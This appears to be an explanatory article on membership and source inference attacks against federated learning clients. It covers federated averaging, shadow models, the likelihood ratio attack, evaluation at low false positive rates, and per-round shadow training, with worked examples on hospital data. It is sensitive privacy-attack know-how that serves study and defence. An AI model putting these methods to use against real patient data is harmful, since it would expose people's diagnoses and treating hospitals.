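# Shadow-model attacks on federated learning clients and the use of generative data augmentation

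## Federated learning and what an attacker inside it can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on the data of many parties without the parties sharing that data. Each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the updated copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with photographs and typed text on phones in mind. The shared models still carry traces of the records, and an attacker who takes part in the training can look for those traces. One way is to build shadow models, which imitate another client's model and whose training records the attacker knows. Attackers often lack suitable data for this, so some researchers have used generative models to produce more.

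Hospitals are the usual example. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* describes a model trained across several centres to detect whether pancreatic cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Pooling all the scans in one place worked best, but privacy constraints often rule it out. A training set for this task consists of people with pancreatic cancer, so anyone who can establish that a particular person's scan was in it learns that person's diagnosis. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point out that membership may be harmless where the data cover the general population, but amounts to medical information where they cover one disease. The attacker must already have at least part of the person's record, but this requirement offers limited protection. When Knolle and colleagues gave the attacker only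 basic facts from emergency records, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, some patients remained easy to identify as members.

### One round of training

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most widely used way of combining updates. At the start of round *t* the server picks a random set of clients, *S*, and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of parameters *w*. Client *k* splits its *n* records into small batches and adjusts the parameters batch by batch, each time moving them a little in the direction that reduces the model's error. It may go through its records several times. The result is its local model, which it returns to the server. The server then takes a weighted average:

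$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}\; w^{k}_{t+1}$$

If three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records take part, their parameters have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the average. The average becomes the new global model and the next round begins. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, for instance, seventeen sites ran thirty rounds, each with two passes over the local data.

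McMahan and colleagues trained two neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed better than either original when both had started from the same random parameters, but badly when they had started from different ones. Federated averaging therefore gives every client the same architecture and the same starting parameters in each round. This also helps an attacker, since any client that wants to imitate another already has both.

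*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cross-silo federations, which have a few clients with a lot of data each, typically organisations, from cross-device federations, which have a great many clients with little data each, such as phones. Some organisations also have little data. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) covered 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals, the smallest of which had 86. The substantial gains from joining went to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

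Clients also hold different data. If all the records were assigned to clients at random, each client's data would follow the same distribution, and a given model's average error on one client's data would, in expectation, equal its average error across all clients. Researchers call such clients IID, for independent and identically distributed. Real clients are mostly non-IID, and may have different mixes of class labels, different kinds of input or very different amounts of data. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* describes a joint model that the US National Institutes of Health and University College London trained to diagnose a rare muscle disease, using data from two sites that differed in imaging equipment, protocols and patients. Laboratory experiments often imitate such differences crudely. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) give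 the example of a digit dataset split so that each client holds only two of the ten digits.

### Membership and source

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. To measure how well an attacker can do it, researchers set up a game, here in the version of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
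2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set (a member), on tails a fresh record from the same population (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record with its class label, can query the model, can draw further records from the population, and has to say which way the coin fell.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, score a nearly identical game by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. Because members and non-members come from the same population, the attacker gets no credit for noticing that a record looks unlike the training data in general. However, the game favors the attacker by letting it draw as many similar records as it likes, when a real attacker may have great trouble finding any.

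In a federation, the training set is the union of the clients' sets, so an attacker can also try to infer which client a record came from. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) formally defined this problem, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the work in *Source Inference Attacks*. The attacker takes a record *z* already known to be in the training set and estimates the probability that it belongs to client *k*, given that client's local model. With *K* clients and no other information, the probability is 1/*K*. If several hospitals train a COVID-19 model together, membership reveals that a patient's record was in the study, and the source also reveals which hospital treated the patient and therefore roughly where the patient lives.

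### Why members are recognisable

A model's loss measures how far its prediction is from the right answer. Training lowers the loss on records in the training set, but it lowers the loss on other records only to the extent that they resemble the training records. A model overfits when the gap between these two losses grows large, and an attacker can use that gap to identify members, the records that were in the training set.

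Yeom and colleagues made the connection exact with a very simple attacker. Suppose the loss can never exceed some bound *B*. The attacker computes the loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/*B*. On non-members it gives that answer at a rate equal to the average loss on fresh records divided by *B*, and on members at a rate equal to the average training loss divided by *B*. The attacker's advantage is the difference:

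$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{average loss on fresh records} - \text{average loss on training records}}{B}$$

For a classifier, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, attacked a model of shopping records that was right on 100% of its training data and 80% of new data. Against this model, the simple rule would have an advantage of 0.2, so it would answer correctly 60% of the time in the game. Their attack on the model's outputs was correct 67.6% of the time.

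Overfitting is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training procedure designed to leak, whose models generalise almost as well as normally trained ones but reveal membership almost perfectly to a colluding attacker who holds the right keys. In a less contrived case, Nasr and colleagues compared two image classifiers with similar gaps between training and test accuracy. Their best attack was 74.3% accurate on the classifier with 25.6 million parameters and 64.3% accurate on the one with 1.7 million. A large network has the capacity to memorise individual records even while it performs well on new ones.

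Federated training can add to overfitting because a client may go over a small dataset many times before the server averages the clients' models. In McMahan and colleagues' digit experiment, networks began to overfit after about twenty passes over 600 images. Hu and colleagues found that the success of source inference depends directly on how much local models overfit, and that they overfit mainly because the clients' data differ.

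### Counting right and wrong accusations

Most attacks produce a score for each record and call the record a member if the score passes a threshold. Take two invented attacks, each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members at one threshold:

| | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 900 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 300 | 1 |
| Accuracy (share of all 2,000 answers that are right) | 80% | 52% |
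| True positive rate (share of members flagged) | 90% | 5% |
| False positive rate (share of non-members flagged) | 30% | 0.1% |
| Share of accusations that are right | 75% | 98% |

The broad attack is much more accurate on the test set, but half the records there are members, a far higher share than in a real population. Among 100,000 patients of whom 1,000 are members, the broad attack would flag 900 members and about 29,700 non-members, so about 97% of the patients it flagged would be non-members. The narrow attack would flag 50 members and about 99 non-members. Being flagged by the narrow attack is therefore some evidence of membership, though far from proof.

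Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack that flags records with low loss as members. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the attack was right 60% of the time. On the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right on all of the 1% with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members. In effect, the attack could reliably identify only records that were not in the training set, which is seldom what an attacker wants.

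The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But it averages over every false positive rate, including rates too high for an accusation of membership to mean anything. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the low-loss attack found 0% of members. Later work has adopted this recommendation. For example, *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack, uses this measure as a main one and gives the AUC only for reference.

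Average results can also understate the risk to individual patients. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per medical dataset on random subsets of patients and computed the attack's AUC separately for each patient. The attack looked little better than guessing over whole datasets but was nearly perfect for some patients. With one large model on a dermatology dataset, about one patient in ten had an AUC of 0.95 or more.

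### What each party can see

A participant receives the global model in every round and knows what it contributed itself. If there are only two clients, as in the muscle-disease federation, a client that knows the averaging weights can subtract its own share and rescale the remainder to recover the other's local model exactly. With more clients, the subtraction leaves a blend of all the others' models, and the attack weakens. In an image-classification test by Nasr and colleagues, a participant's attack accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. A participant also has little means of telling which of the others supplied a record, so Hu and colleagues treat source inference as an attack by the server.

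The server normally receives each client's local model separately and knows who sent it. Hu and colleagues derive a simple rule the server can use to guess which client held a given record. It computes the loss on the record under each local model and picks the client with the smallest loss. In one of their experiments the rule was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Their derivation compares a client's loss with the loss expected from models that never trained on the record, but the rule omits that comparison. A hospital with many similar scans might therefore show a low loss on a scan it never held.

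In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) show how much an attacker gains from seeing each client's model separately. They attacked a federation of four medical centres from the server's position, comparing each centre's update with the change that training on a candidate scan would produce. The attack's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, but it fell to between 0.23 and 0.56 when a cryptographic protocol let the server see only the sum of the updates. The attacker in this test held the original scans, so the high figures are an upper bound.

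Bai and colleagues describe an eavesdropper on the connection who may intercept the global model as the server sends it to a client, a local model as a client sends it back, or both, but cannot alter them. Someone who only uses the finished model sees even less. Knolle and colleagues note that federated training offers no protection against such a user, because their attack needs only the finished model's predictions.

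That last user has black-box access, meaning that they can submit inputs and see only the model's predictions. Participants and servers have white-box access, so they also see the model's structure, parameters and internal computations, which they need to train it. Nasr and colleagues measured how much the extra access helps an attacker, using a centrally trained model of hospital discharge records from Texas. The attack was 63.0% accurate with predictions alone and 63.3% accurate when the outputs of the hidden layers were added. Using gradients gave 68.3%. The gradient of the loss on a record shows how each parameter would have to change to fit that record better. Training drives this gradient towards zero for members, so a record with a large gradient was probably not in the training set.

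An insider can also compare versions of the model over time. In the federated image-classification test, a server reached 57.4% attack accuracy using five early rounds, up to the 25th, and 85.1% using five later rounds, from the 100th to the 300th. The later rounds presumably reveal more because models learn general features first and the peculiarities of individual records afterwards.

A passive attacker, who follows the protocol and only studies what it receives, can do all of this. An active attacker interferes with the training. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker changes the parameters to increase the loss on the target record, then sends them on. The next round of training sharply reduces that loss if a client holds the record, but changes it little if no client does. A malicious server can also cut one client off from the others' updates, so that the client's model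 retains more information about its own data. On the Texas records, with four participants, active methods raised the server's accuracy from 66.4% to 71.7% and a participant's from 62.4% to 66.4%. On one of the image models, the server's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 92.1%.

These are accuracies on balanced test sets, with all the weaknesses of that measure. They also depend on the strong assumption that the attacker already knows some of the members. Nasr and colleagues trained their attack on known members, 4,000 in the Texas case, where each participant held 8,000 records. Few real attackers would have such a list. An attacker without one can train a shadow model on similar records. Because the attacker chose the training records, it knows which records are members and can learn how the model's behavior on them differs from its behavior on other records.

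## How shadow models reveal who was in the training data

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models to attack classifiers that the attacker can only query. Google and Amazon trained some of the target models as a paid service, without disclosing the learning algorithm or the model's structure. The attacker cannot see any parameters, but it can upload its own data to the same service to obtain a model of the same kind, called a shadow model. Similar models trained in the same way on similar data tend to behave alike, so a test that identifies the shadow models' training records may also work on the target.

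### The procedure

1. The attacker collects auxiliary data. Shokri and colleagues assumed that these records resemble the target's training data but don't overlap with it, since any overlap would make the attack easier.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker draws two random sets of equal size from the auxiliary data. It trains the shadow model on one set and holds the other back. Different shadow models may share records.
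3. The attacker submits both sets to the finished shadow model and stores the predictions. A prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each class. Predictions on the training set get the membership label "in" and predictions on the held-back set get the label "out".
4. The attacker pools the predictions from all the shadow models and sorts them by the class label of the record. For each class it trains an attack classifier, which takes a prediction and estimates the probability that the record was "in".
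5. The attacker submits the record it cares about to the target model and passes the prediction to the attack classifier for that record's class.

The attack uses one classifier per class because a model's probabilities differ from class to class, even for non-members. These classifiers can be small. Shokri and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units, or had Google's service train the attack classifier as well. Most of the work is in producing training examples for the classifiers. In their test on shopping records, 20 shadow models, each with 10,000 records "in" and 10,000 "out", gave 400,000 labelled predictions, or about 4,000 for each of the 100 classes.

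### What the first attack achieved

Each shopping record listed which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the target model sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. Against a model that Google's service had trained on 10,000 such records, the attack found 99.4% of the members, and 93.5% of the records it labeled as members were members (its precision). Half of the records in the test were members, so guessing would have had a precision of 50%. For the median class, precision was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration. On the Texas hospital records, precision was 65.7% overall but above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 medical procedures that the model predicted.

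The attack failed on other data. Its precision was 51.7% on the handwritten digits that McMahan and colleagues also used, and 50.3% on census records, where the model only had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The number of classes seems to matter a lot. When Shokri and colleagues sorted the same shopping records into 2 styles instead of 100, precision fell to 50.5%, and with 10 styles it was 55.0%. They suggest that a model with more classes has to remember more about its data. However, the model also overfitted more as the number of classes grew. Its accuracy on new records fell from 98.4% with 2 classes to 65.9% with 100, while its training accuracy stayed near 100%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more classes from the effect of overfitting.

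Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage, since one of the Amazon models had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than Google's and still leaked less. But many of the target models were poor. The two image classifiers with the largest training sets classified 60% and 20% of new images correctly, so high attack precision against such models is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a well-trained one.

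### Shadow models without real data

Shokri and colleagues also examined attacks by someone with no real records for training shadow models. Their results are the earliest evidence on whether synthetic data can replace real data, and later papers rely on them. For example, Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, call it reasonable to assume that an attacker has suitable shadow data, because the attacker could synthesise it.

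One method of generating synthetic customer records requires only summary statistics. An attacker who knows what share of customers buys each product can use that share as the probability of including the product in a record, choosing each product independently. This preserves the popularity of each product but loses the correlations between products, such as the tendency of people who buy nappies to buy baby food.

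The other method needs only the target model and the format of a record. The attacker picks a class and starts from a random record. It changes some randomly chosen entries, submits the result to the target model, and keeps the change unless the model's probability for the chosen class falls. At first it changes up to 128 of the 600 entries at a time, then fewer after repeated failures, but never fewer than four. Once the chosen class is the model's top prediction and its probability exceeds a threshold, the attacker accepts the record with a chance equal to that probability, and otherwise keeps searching. The attacker hopes that records the model classifies confidently will resemble those it was trained on. In the experiment, the threshold was only 0.2 and the average confidence on accepted records was 0.24, so the resemblance may have been loose.

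The attacker uses these high-confidence records both to train the shadow models and as the held-back "out" records, so the attack classifier must find some difference between confident predictions on members and those on non-members, rather than merely recognise high confidence.

The table compares attacks on the same Google-trained model using the three kinds of shadow data. Shokri and colleagues reported precision and recall (the true positive rate). The last two columns can be calculated from these because half of the tested records were members.

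| | Real records | Records from statistics | Records from the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | none | 187,300 | 30,000 |
| Shadow models | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Precision | 93.5% | 79.5% | 89.6% |
| Recall | 99.4% | 99.1% | 52.6% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 26% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 87% | 73% |

The paper's introduction gives the accuracy with fully synthetic data as 90%, which matches the precision of the attack that used the target model. That attack missed almost half of the members, and its accuracy on the balanced test was about 73%. The statistics-based attack missed almost no members but misclassified about a quarter of the non-members as members.

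The comparison is also uneven because one method had six times as many records as the other and more than twice as many shadow models. This is partly because searching for records with the target model took many queries, an average of 156 per record and about 4.7 million for the whole set. The search also struggled with rare classes. Precision was below 10% for a few classes, each of which made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, some with fewer than 30 records. The target model had been trained on too few examples of these classes to guide the search. Shokri and colleagues add that the search may fail for high-resolution images, where the space of possible records is far larger.

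Imperfect real data did better. On records of places people had visited, precision was 67.8% with real shadow data, 66.6% when random values replaced 10% of the entries, and 61.3% when they replaced 20%. Together, these results suggest that shadow data need not be exact, at least for simple yes/no records and a badly overfitted target. They don't establish that synthetic data are enough in general. Even the best false positive rate in the table is about sixty times the 0.1% at which researchers now compare attacks.

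### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues re-tested Shokri and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, using a target model that classified about 90% of new images correctly. The attack was 59.6% accurate, barely better than the 59.4% achieved by a simple threshold on the loss. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.3% of the training-set members.

Some records are easier to classify than others. A model will classify a clear photograph of a ship confidently whether or not it trained on that photograph, but will classify a strange one confidently only if it trained on it. An attack classifier given only the prediction and the class label cannot distinguish an easy record the model never trained on from a hard one it did. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) therefore compares the target model's score on a record with the scores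 from shadow models, some trained with that record and some without it.

The derivation starts from a choice between two hypotheses. Because the other training records vary and training is itself partly random, a training procedure can produce many different models. Let $Q_{in}$ be the distribution of these models when the record is in the training set, and $Q_{out}$ the distribution when it is not. The attacker holds one model, *f*, and must decide which distribution it came from. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the test that catches the most members at any given false positive rate is to compute

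$$\Lambda = \frac{p(f \mid Q_{in})}{p(f \mid Q_{out})}$$

and accuse when the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole neural network, so Carlini and colleagues replace the model with one number, its confidence *p* in the record's correct class. This gives up some of the lemma's guarantee, since the test can now be the best only among those that use this number. Confidences also crowd together near 0 and 1, which makes their distribution awkward to describe. The transformation

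$$\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

spreads them out. A confidence of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes about 2 and 98.2% becomes 4. The transformed scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so the attacker needs only a mean and a variance for the shadow models trained with the record, and another mean and variance for those trained without it. With $N(\phi; \mu, \sigma^2)$ for the height of the normal curve at $\phi$, the ratio becomes

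$$\Lambda = \frac{N(\phi;\, \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{N(\phi;\, \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

Suppose that the scores on some record average 4 for shadow models trained with it and 2 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target model gives the record a score of 3.8, which is a confidence of 97.8%. Then

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(3.8-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.8-2)^2/2}} = \frac{e^{-0.02}}{e^{-1.62}} = e^{1.6} \approx 5$$

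The score is about five times as likely if the target trained on the record as if it did not. The probability that the record is a member also depends on how common members are among the candidates. If half of the candidates are members, the score raises that probability from 50% to 83%, but if one in a hundred is, it raises it only from 1% to about 5%.

Suppose an easier record has an average score of 4 in shadow models trained with it and 3.9 in those trained without it. The same score of 3.8 then gives a ratio of 0.99, which is no evidence of membership. A threshold on the loss would treat the two records the same way.

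This version of the attack is called online because the attacker has to train shadow models on the record itself, so it can't start until it knows which record to test. If it has a pool of candidate records, it can use the same shadow models to test all of them by training each model on a random half of the pool. Each record is then in the training set of about half of the models. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 shadow models, so for each record, 128 were trained with it and 128 without it.

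The offline version uses only shadow models trained without the record, so the attacker can prepare them in advance. It asks how surprising the target's score would be if the record were a non-member:

$$\Lambda_{offline} = 1 - \Pr[Z > \phi], \qquad Z \sim N(\mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)$$

In the first example, a non-member would score above 3.8 about 3.6% of the time, so the result is 0.964. This suggests membership, but an attacker who tolerates a false positive rate of only 0.1% would need a score above 5.09. Members average 4, so a model trained on this record would exceed that threshold only about 14% of the time. Strict thresholds miss most members even when membership shifts the score considerably, which is why good attacks can have low true positive rates.

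### Why LiRA changed how attacks are judged

On the same CIFAR-10 models, LiRA found 8.4% of members at the 0.1% false positive rate, nearly thirty times the 0.3% found by the attack classifier of Shokri and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 27.6% and 1.6%. Comparing the attacks by accuracy understates the improvement, because LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, only about four percentage points higher than the classifier's.

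The ranking of older attacks also changed. One attack, which made confident guesses only about outliers, had an accuracy of 53.5%, among the worst that Carlini and colleagues measured. But at the strict false positive rate it found 2.2% of members, more than any other earlier attack on CIFAR-10. LiRA showed that an attack could confidently identify far more members than its accuracy suggested. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), LiRA is still the main benchmark for new methods.

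The gain came from several changes to the attack. A single loss threshold found no members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues raised the share found to 1.7% by setting a separate threshold for each record, using shadow models trained with and without it. Transforming the confidence raised the share to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. The curves let the attacker estimate the probability of rare events from few models, whereas counting how many of 256 shadow models scored higher cannot accurately measure a one-in-a-thousand chance. Also querying the target on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the image raised the share to 8.4%, because the target had trained on such copies too. The offline version reached 7.1%.

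Scoring each record separately also shows whose data is most exposed. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images with random, mostly wrong class labels to a training set, these images were much easier to identify as members than ordinary ones. A model can learn to predict such a label only by memorising the image. Correctly labelled images from another collection were also somewhat easier to identify than ordinary ones. In hospital data, the comparable record would be that of a patient whose case is unlike the others.

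### Weaker results under realistic conditions

The original evaluation of LiRA favored the attacker in several ways, and Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested how much this mattered. They first repeated the original set-up on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models, and the attack identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The target's training and test accuracy were fairly close, at 99.9% and 93.6%, but its average loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images. Stronger measures against overfitting, such as heavier alteration of the training images, cut that ratio to 1.9 without reducing test accuracy, and the attack then identified 2.7% of members. It identified 0.5% when the target started from a model already trained on a large general image collection.

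Setting the thresholds is also difficult. Carlini and colleagues, like most later researchers, set them using the target's scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker does not have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set them using the shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On the better-trained CIFAR-10 targets, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. If one in every hundred candidates was a member, about 67% of accusations against these targets were correct on average, compared with about 95% for the overfitted targets. The thresholds therefore transferred well only where the leak was already large.

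They also repeated the attack twelve times, changing only the random choices in training and in the division of data among the shadow models. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, only 367 (7.6%) were flagged in all twelve. Any two runs had roughly half of their flagged images in common. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. A list of individuals flagged in a single run is therefore weak evidence about any one of them, even if its overall error rate looks excellent.

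These tests used centrally trained models. A federated client that makes many passes over a small dataset may resemble the overfitted targets more than the well-trained ones, but that depends on how each client trains, and the experiments did not test this.

### What makes a shadow model informative

A shadow model is useful if it shows how the target would have behaved with or without a given record. Training many shadow models takes a lot of computation, so Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, tested a shortcut. They doubled the number of models by copying each one and setting some of the copy's parameters to zero at random. When they ran LiRA with these enlarged sets on CIFAR-100, the attack performed worse than it did with the same number of separately trained models.

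Bai and colleagues measured how closely the shadow models behaved like the target by fitting normal curves to the models' scores on training data and calculating how much the shadow and target curves overlapped. Deleting 5% or 8% of the parameters in the convolutional layers, which hold about 99% of the network's parameters, reduced the overlap and weakened the attack.

When the deletions were confined to the last layer, which holds under 0.5% of the parameters, each copy behaved much like its original. Bai and colleagues measured the variety of the models' outputs by their entropy. It grew less with these copies than with newly trained models, and the attack barely improved. This makes sense because LiRA relies on an estimate of how widely scores spread from one training run to another, and near-duplicates make the spread look narrower than it is.

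The copies also shared their originals' training records. In a separate test with ordinary shadow models, Bai and colleagues varied how many distinct subsets of the auxiliary data the models trained on. The attack worked best when each model had its own subset. A record's score depends partly on which similar records are in the training set, so an attacker who reuses subsets sees fewer combinations of similar records.

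Their remedy was a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer has several interchangeable blocks, called experts. Choosing one block per layer gives a complete model, so four layers of four blocks give 256 possible models that share parts. Bai and colleagues assigned each model its own random portion of the data, penalised pairs for producing similar outputs, and then trained the selected models a little further so that they fitted their data about as closely as the target did. On CIFAR-100, online LiRA with these shared models found 53% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for 128 separately trained models, in about an eighth of the computing time. In a smaller test of the offline attack, adding the similarity penalties raised the figure from 35% to 42%. Bai and colleagues expect the method to do worse when the attacker has little auxiliary data.

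They also tried distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's predictions instead of the true class labels. LiRA with 64 distilled shadow models found only 17% of members, compared with 53% for ordinary shadow models in the same test. Bai and colleagues think this is partly because learning from another model's probabilities reduces overfitting. A shadow model may imitate the target's predictions quite well in general and still fail to show how the target behaves on its own training records.

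An attacker's shadow models can work well without copying the target's design and training recipe exactly. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, using a slightly wider or narrower version of the same network, or a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters), made almost no difference. Against one ready-made model, shadow models of a different depth lowered the true positive rate from 5% to 4%. The mistake that weakened the attack most was guessing wrongly how the target's owner had altered the training images. Larger differences in architecture can also weaken the attack significantly. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) found this when shadow and target models came from different families, though it used only four shadow models per test.

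*Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports better results for the attacker, describing attacks that stay effective when the shadow model's data, architecture or training settings differ from the target's, with over 95% accuracy in one case. The findings may disagree partly because of the measure used, since a mismatch can make the attacker's most confident guesses about membership less reliable while average accuracy stays high. If the target's owner adapted an existing model to a new task, the attacker may be able to work out the training settings. Pradhan, Tobaben and Jälkö (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, chose the shadow models' settings by matching those models' outputs to the target's, and their attack did nearly as well as one that used the true settings.

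An insider in a federation already has the architecture and usually the training settings, but may lack suitable data for training shadow models. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of different training data using a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 with images of the same ten classes from another source. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models trained on images the target had never used, so the attacker does not need any of the target's own records. But when the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on images from the other source, the attack found fewer members at low false positive rates. Its AUC was much higher, which Carlini and colleagues could not explain, so the mismatched data would have appeared to help the attacker if they had measured only AUC.

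## Training shadow models alongside the federated rounds

A federation produces a new model in every round, and an insider can keep them all. As training goes on, a client's model usually gains confidence faster on the records it trains on than on other records. An attacker can check whether the model's confidence on a suspect record follows that pattern across rounds, but it first has to learn the pattern from records whose membership it knows, which requires a shadow model from every round.

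### One shadow model per round

Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025), in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, set out the procedure for a federation that runs for *n* rounds:

1. The attacker collects two sets of auxiliary data that follow the same distribution as the target client's data. It will train on one set (the shadow members) and never on the other.
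2. In each round *t*, the attacker copies the global model that the server has just sent out and trains the copy on the shadow members. The result is the shadow model $S_t$. Meanwhile, the target client trains the same global model on its own records and produces $M_t$.
3. The attacker chooses a number $R(M, x)$ that tends to differ between members and non-members, such as the probability that model *M* gives to the correct class of record *x*. It computes this number for every auxiliary record under every shadow model. Each record then has a series $(R(S_1,x), \dots, R(S_n,x))$ and a membership label.
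4. The attacker trains an attack classifier on the labelled series.
5. The attacker computes the series $(R(M_1,x), \dots, R(M_n,x))$ for the suspect record, using the target's models, and the classifier returns a probability of membership.

Some invented confidences show what the history adds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow member | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
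| Shadow non-member, hard to classify | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Shadow non-member, easy to classify | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Suspect record, in the target's models | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

An attacker who saw only the last round could not tell the suspect record from the easy non-member. The full series shows that the suspect record started low and climbed, as the shadow member did. The history therefore gives some indication of how hard a record is, which LiRA has to estimate by training many separate shadow models.

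The target client has been training on its records since the first round, and its earlier updates are part of the global model, so each round starts from a model that already fits those records a little. If a server trains its copies on the side and discards them, the global model never comes to fit the shadow members in this way, and the classifier learns from weaker signs of membership than the target's members show. According to Bai and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2022) got around this by having the server submit the shadow model's update to the average as if it came from an ordinary client, which brings the confidences on shadow members closer to those on the target's members. An attacking participant doesn't have this problem, because its own local model already contributes to the average and can serve as the shadow model, with the participant's own records as the shadow members.

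### What to measure in each round

Nasr and colleagues measured nearly everything a white-box attacker can compute for a record: the output of every layer, the loss, and the gradient for the parameters of every layer. In their attack, a separate small network processes each of these inputs, and another network combines the results into one score. Against a federation, the attack stacks the values from several rounds before processing them. Attacking each round's model separately and combining the answers would miss how the values change together. The method requires a lot of computation, and Nasr and colleagues used only five rounds per target because their computing resources were limited.

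Nasr and colleagues analyzed only one model layer by layer, a centrally trained image classifier called AlexNet, and much of the information from its layers was redundant. An attack using the last layer's gradient alone was 75.1% accurate, compared with 72.6% for the fourth layer from the end and 75.18% for the outputs and gradients of all layers combined. Early layers hold less information about particular records because they extract simple features that most images share. But AlexNet's predictions alone already gave about 74%, so gradients added little. On a larger classifier, DenseNet, gradients raised the accuracy from 67.7% to 74.3%, but they did not report which layers were responsible.

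Nasr and colleagues also tried training their attack network on a single shadow model instead of known members, again with centrally trained targets. Accuracy fell by three to ten percentage points, from 74.3% to 64.2% on DenseNet and from 68.3% to 65.3% on the Texas hospital records. For the image models, the shadow model's training set even overlapped with the target's, because there were too few images for separate sets. Their federated results all relied on known members, so an attacker with only shadow models would probably do worse.

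Later attacks still used the history of the rounds but recorded only one number for each. Bai and colleagues describe a 2021 attack in which an eavesdropper records only the probability each local model assigns to the correct class. It performed about as well as the attack by Nasr and colleagues and used much less memory and computation, but its attacker still knew some of the training records. Gu and colleagues' attack, CS-MIA (for confidence series), replaced those known members with shadow models. The server can also select the target client in every round, instead of choosing clients at random, so that the series has no gaps.

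CS-MIA's published results were too high. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez obtained the code and found that it filled in the confidence series one round at a time while the software reshuffled the records between rounds. A row that should have held one record's history therefore mixed confidences from different records with the same membership label. If the code built its test rows in the same way, the mistake would have made the task much easier. If a single confidence gave the right answer 70% of the time, a majority vote over eleven confidences from eleven different members would be right about 92% of the time, because their errors would be independent. Eleven confidences from one record would help far less, because an attacker who misjudges a record in one round tends to misjudge it in the next.

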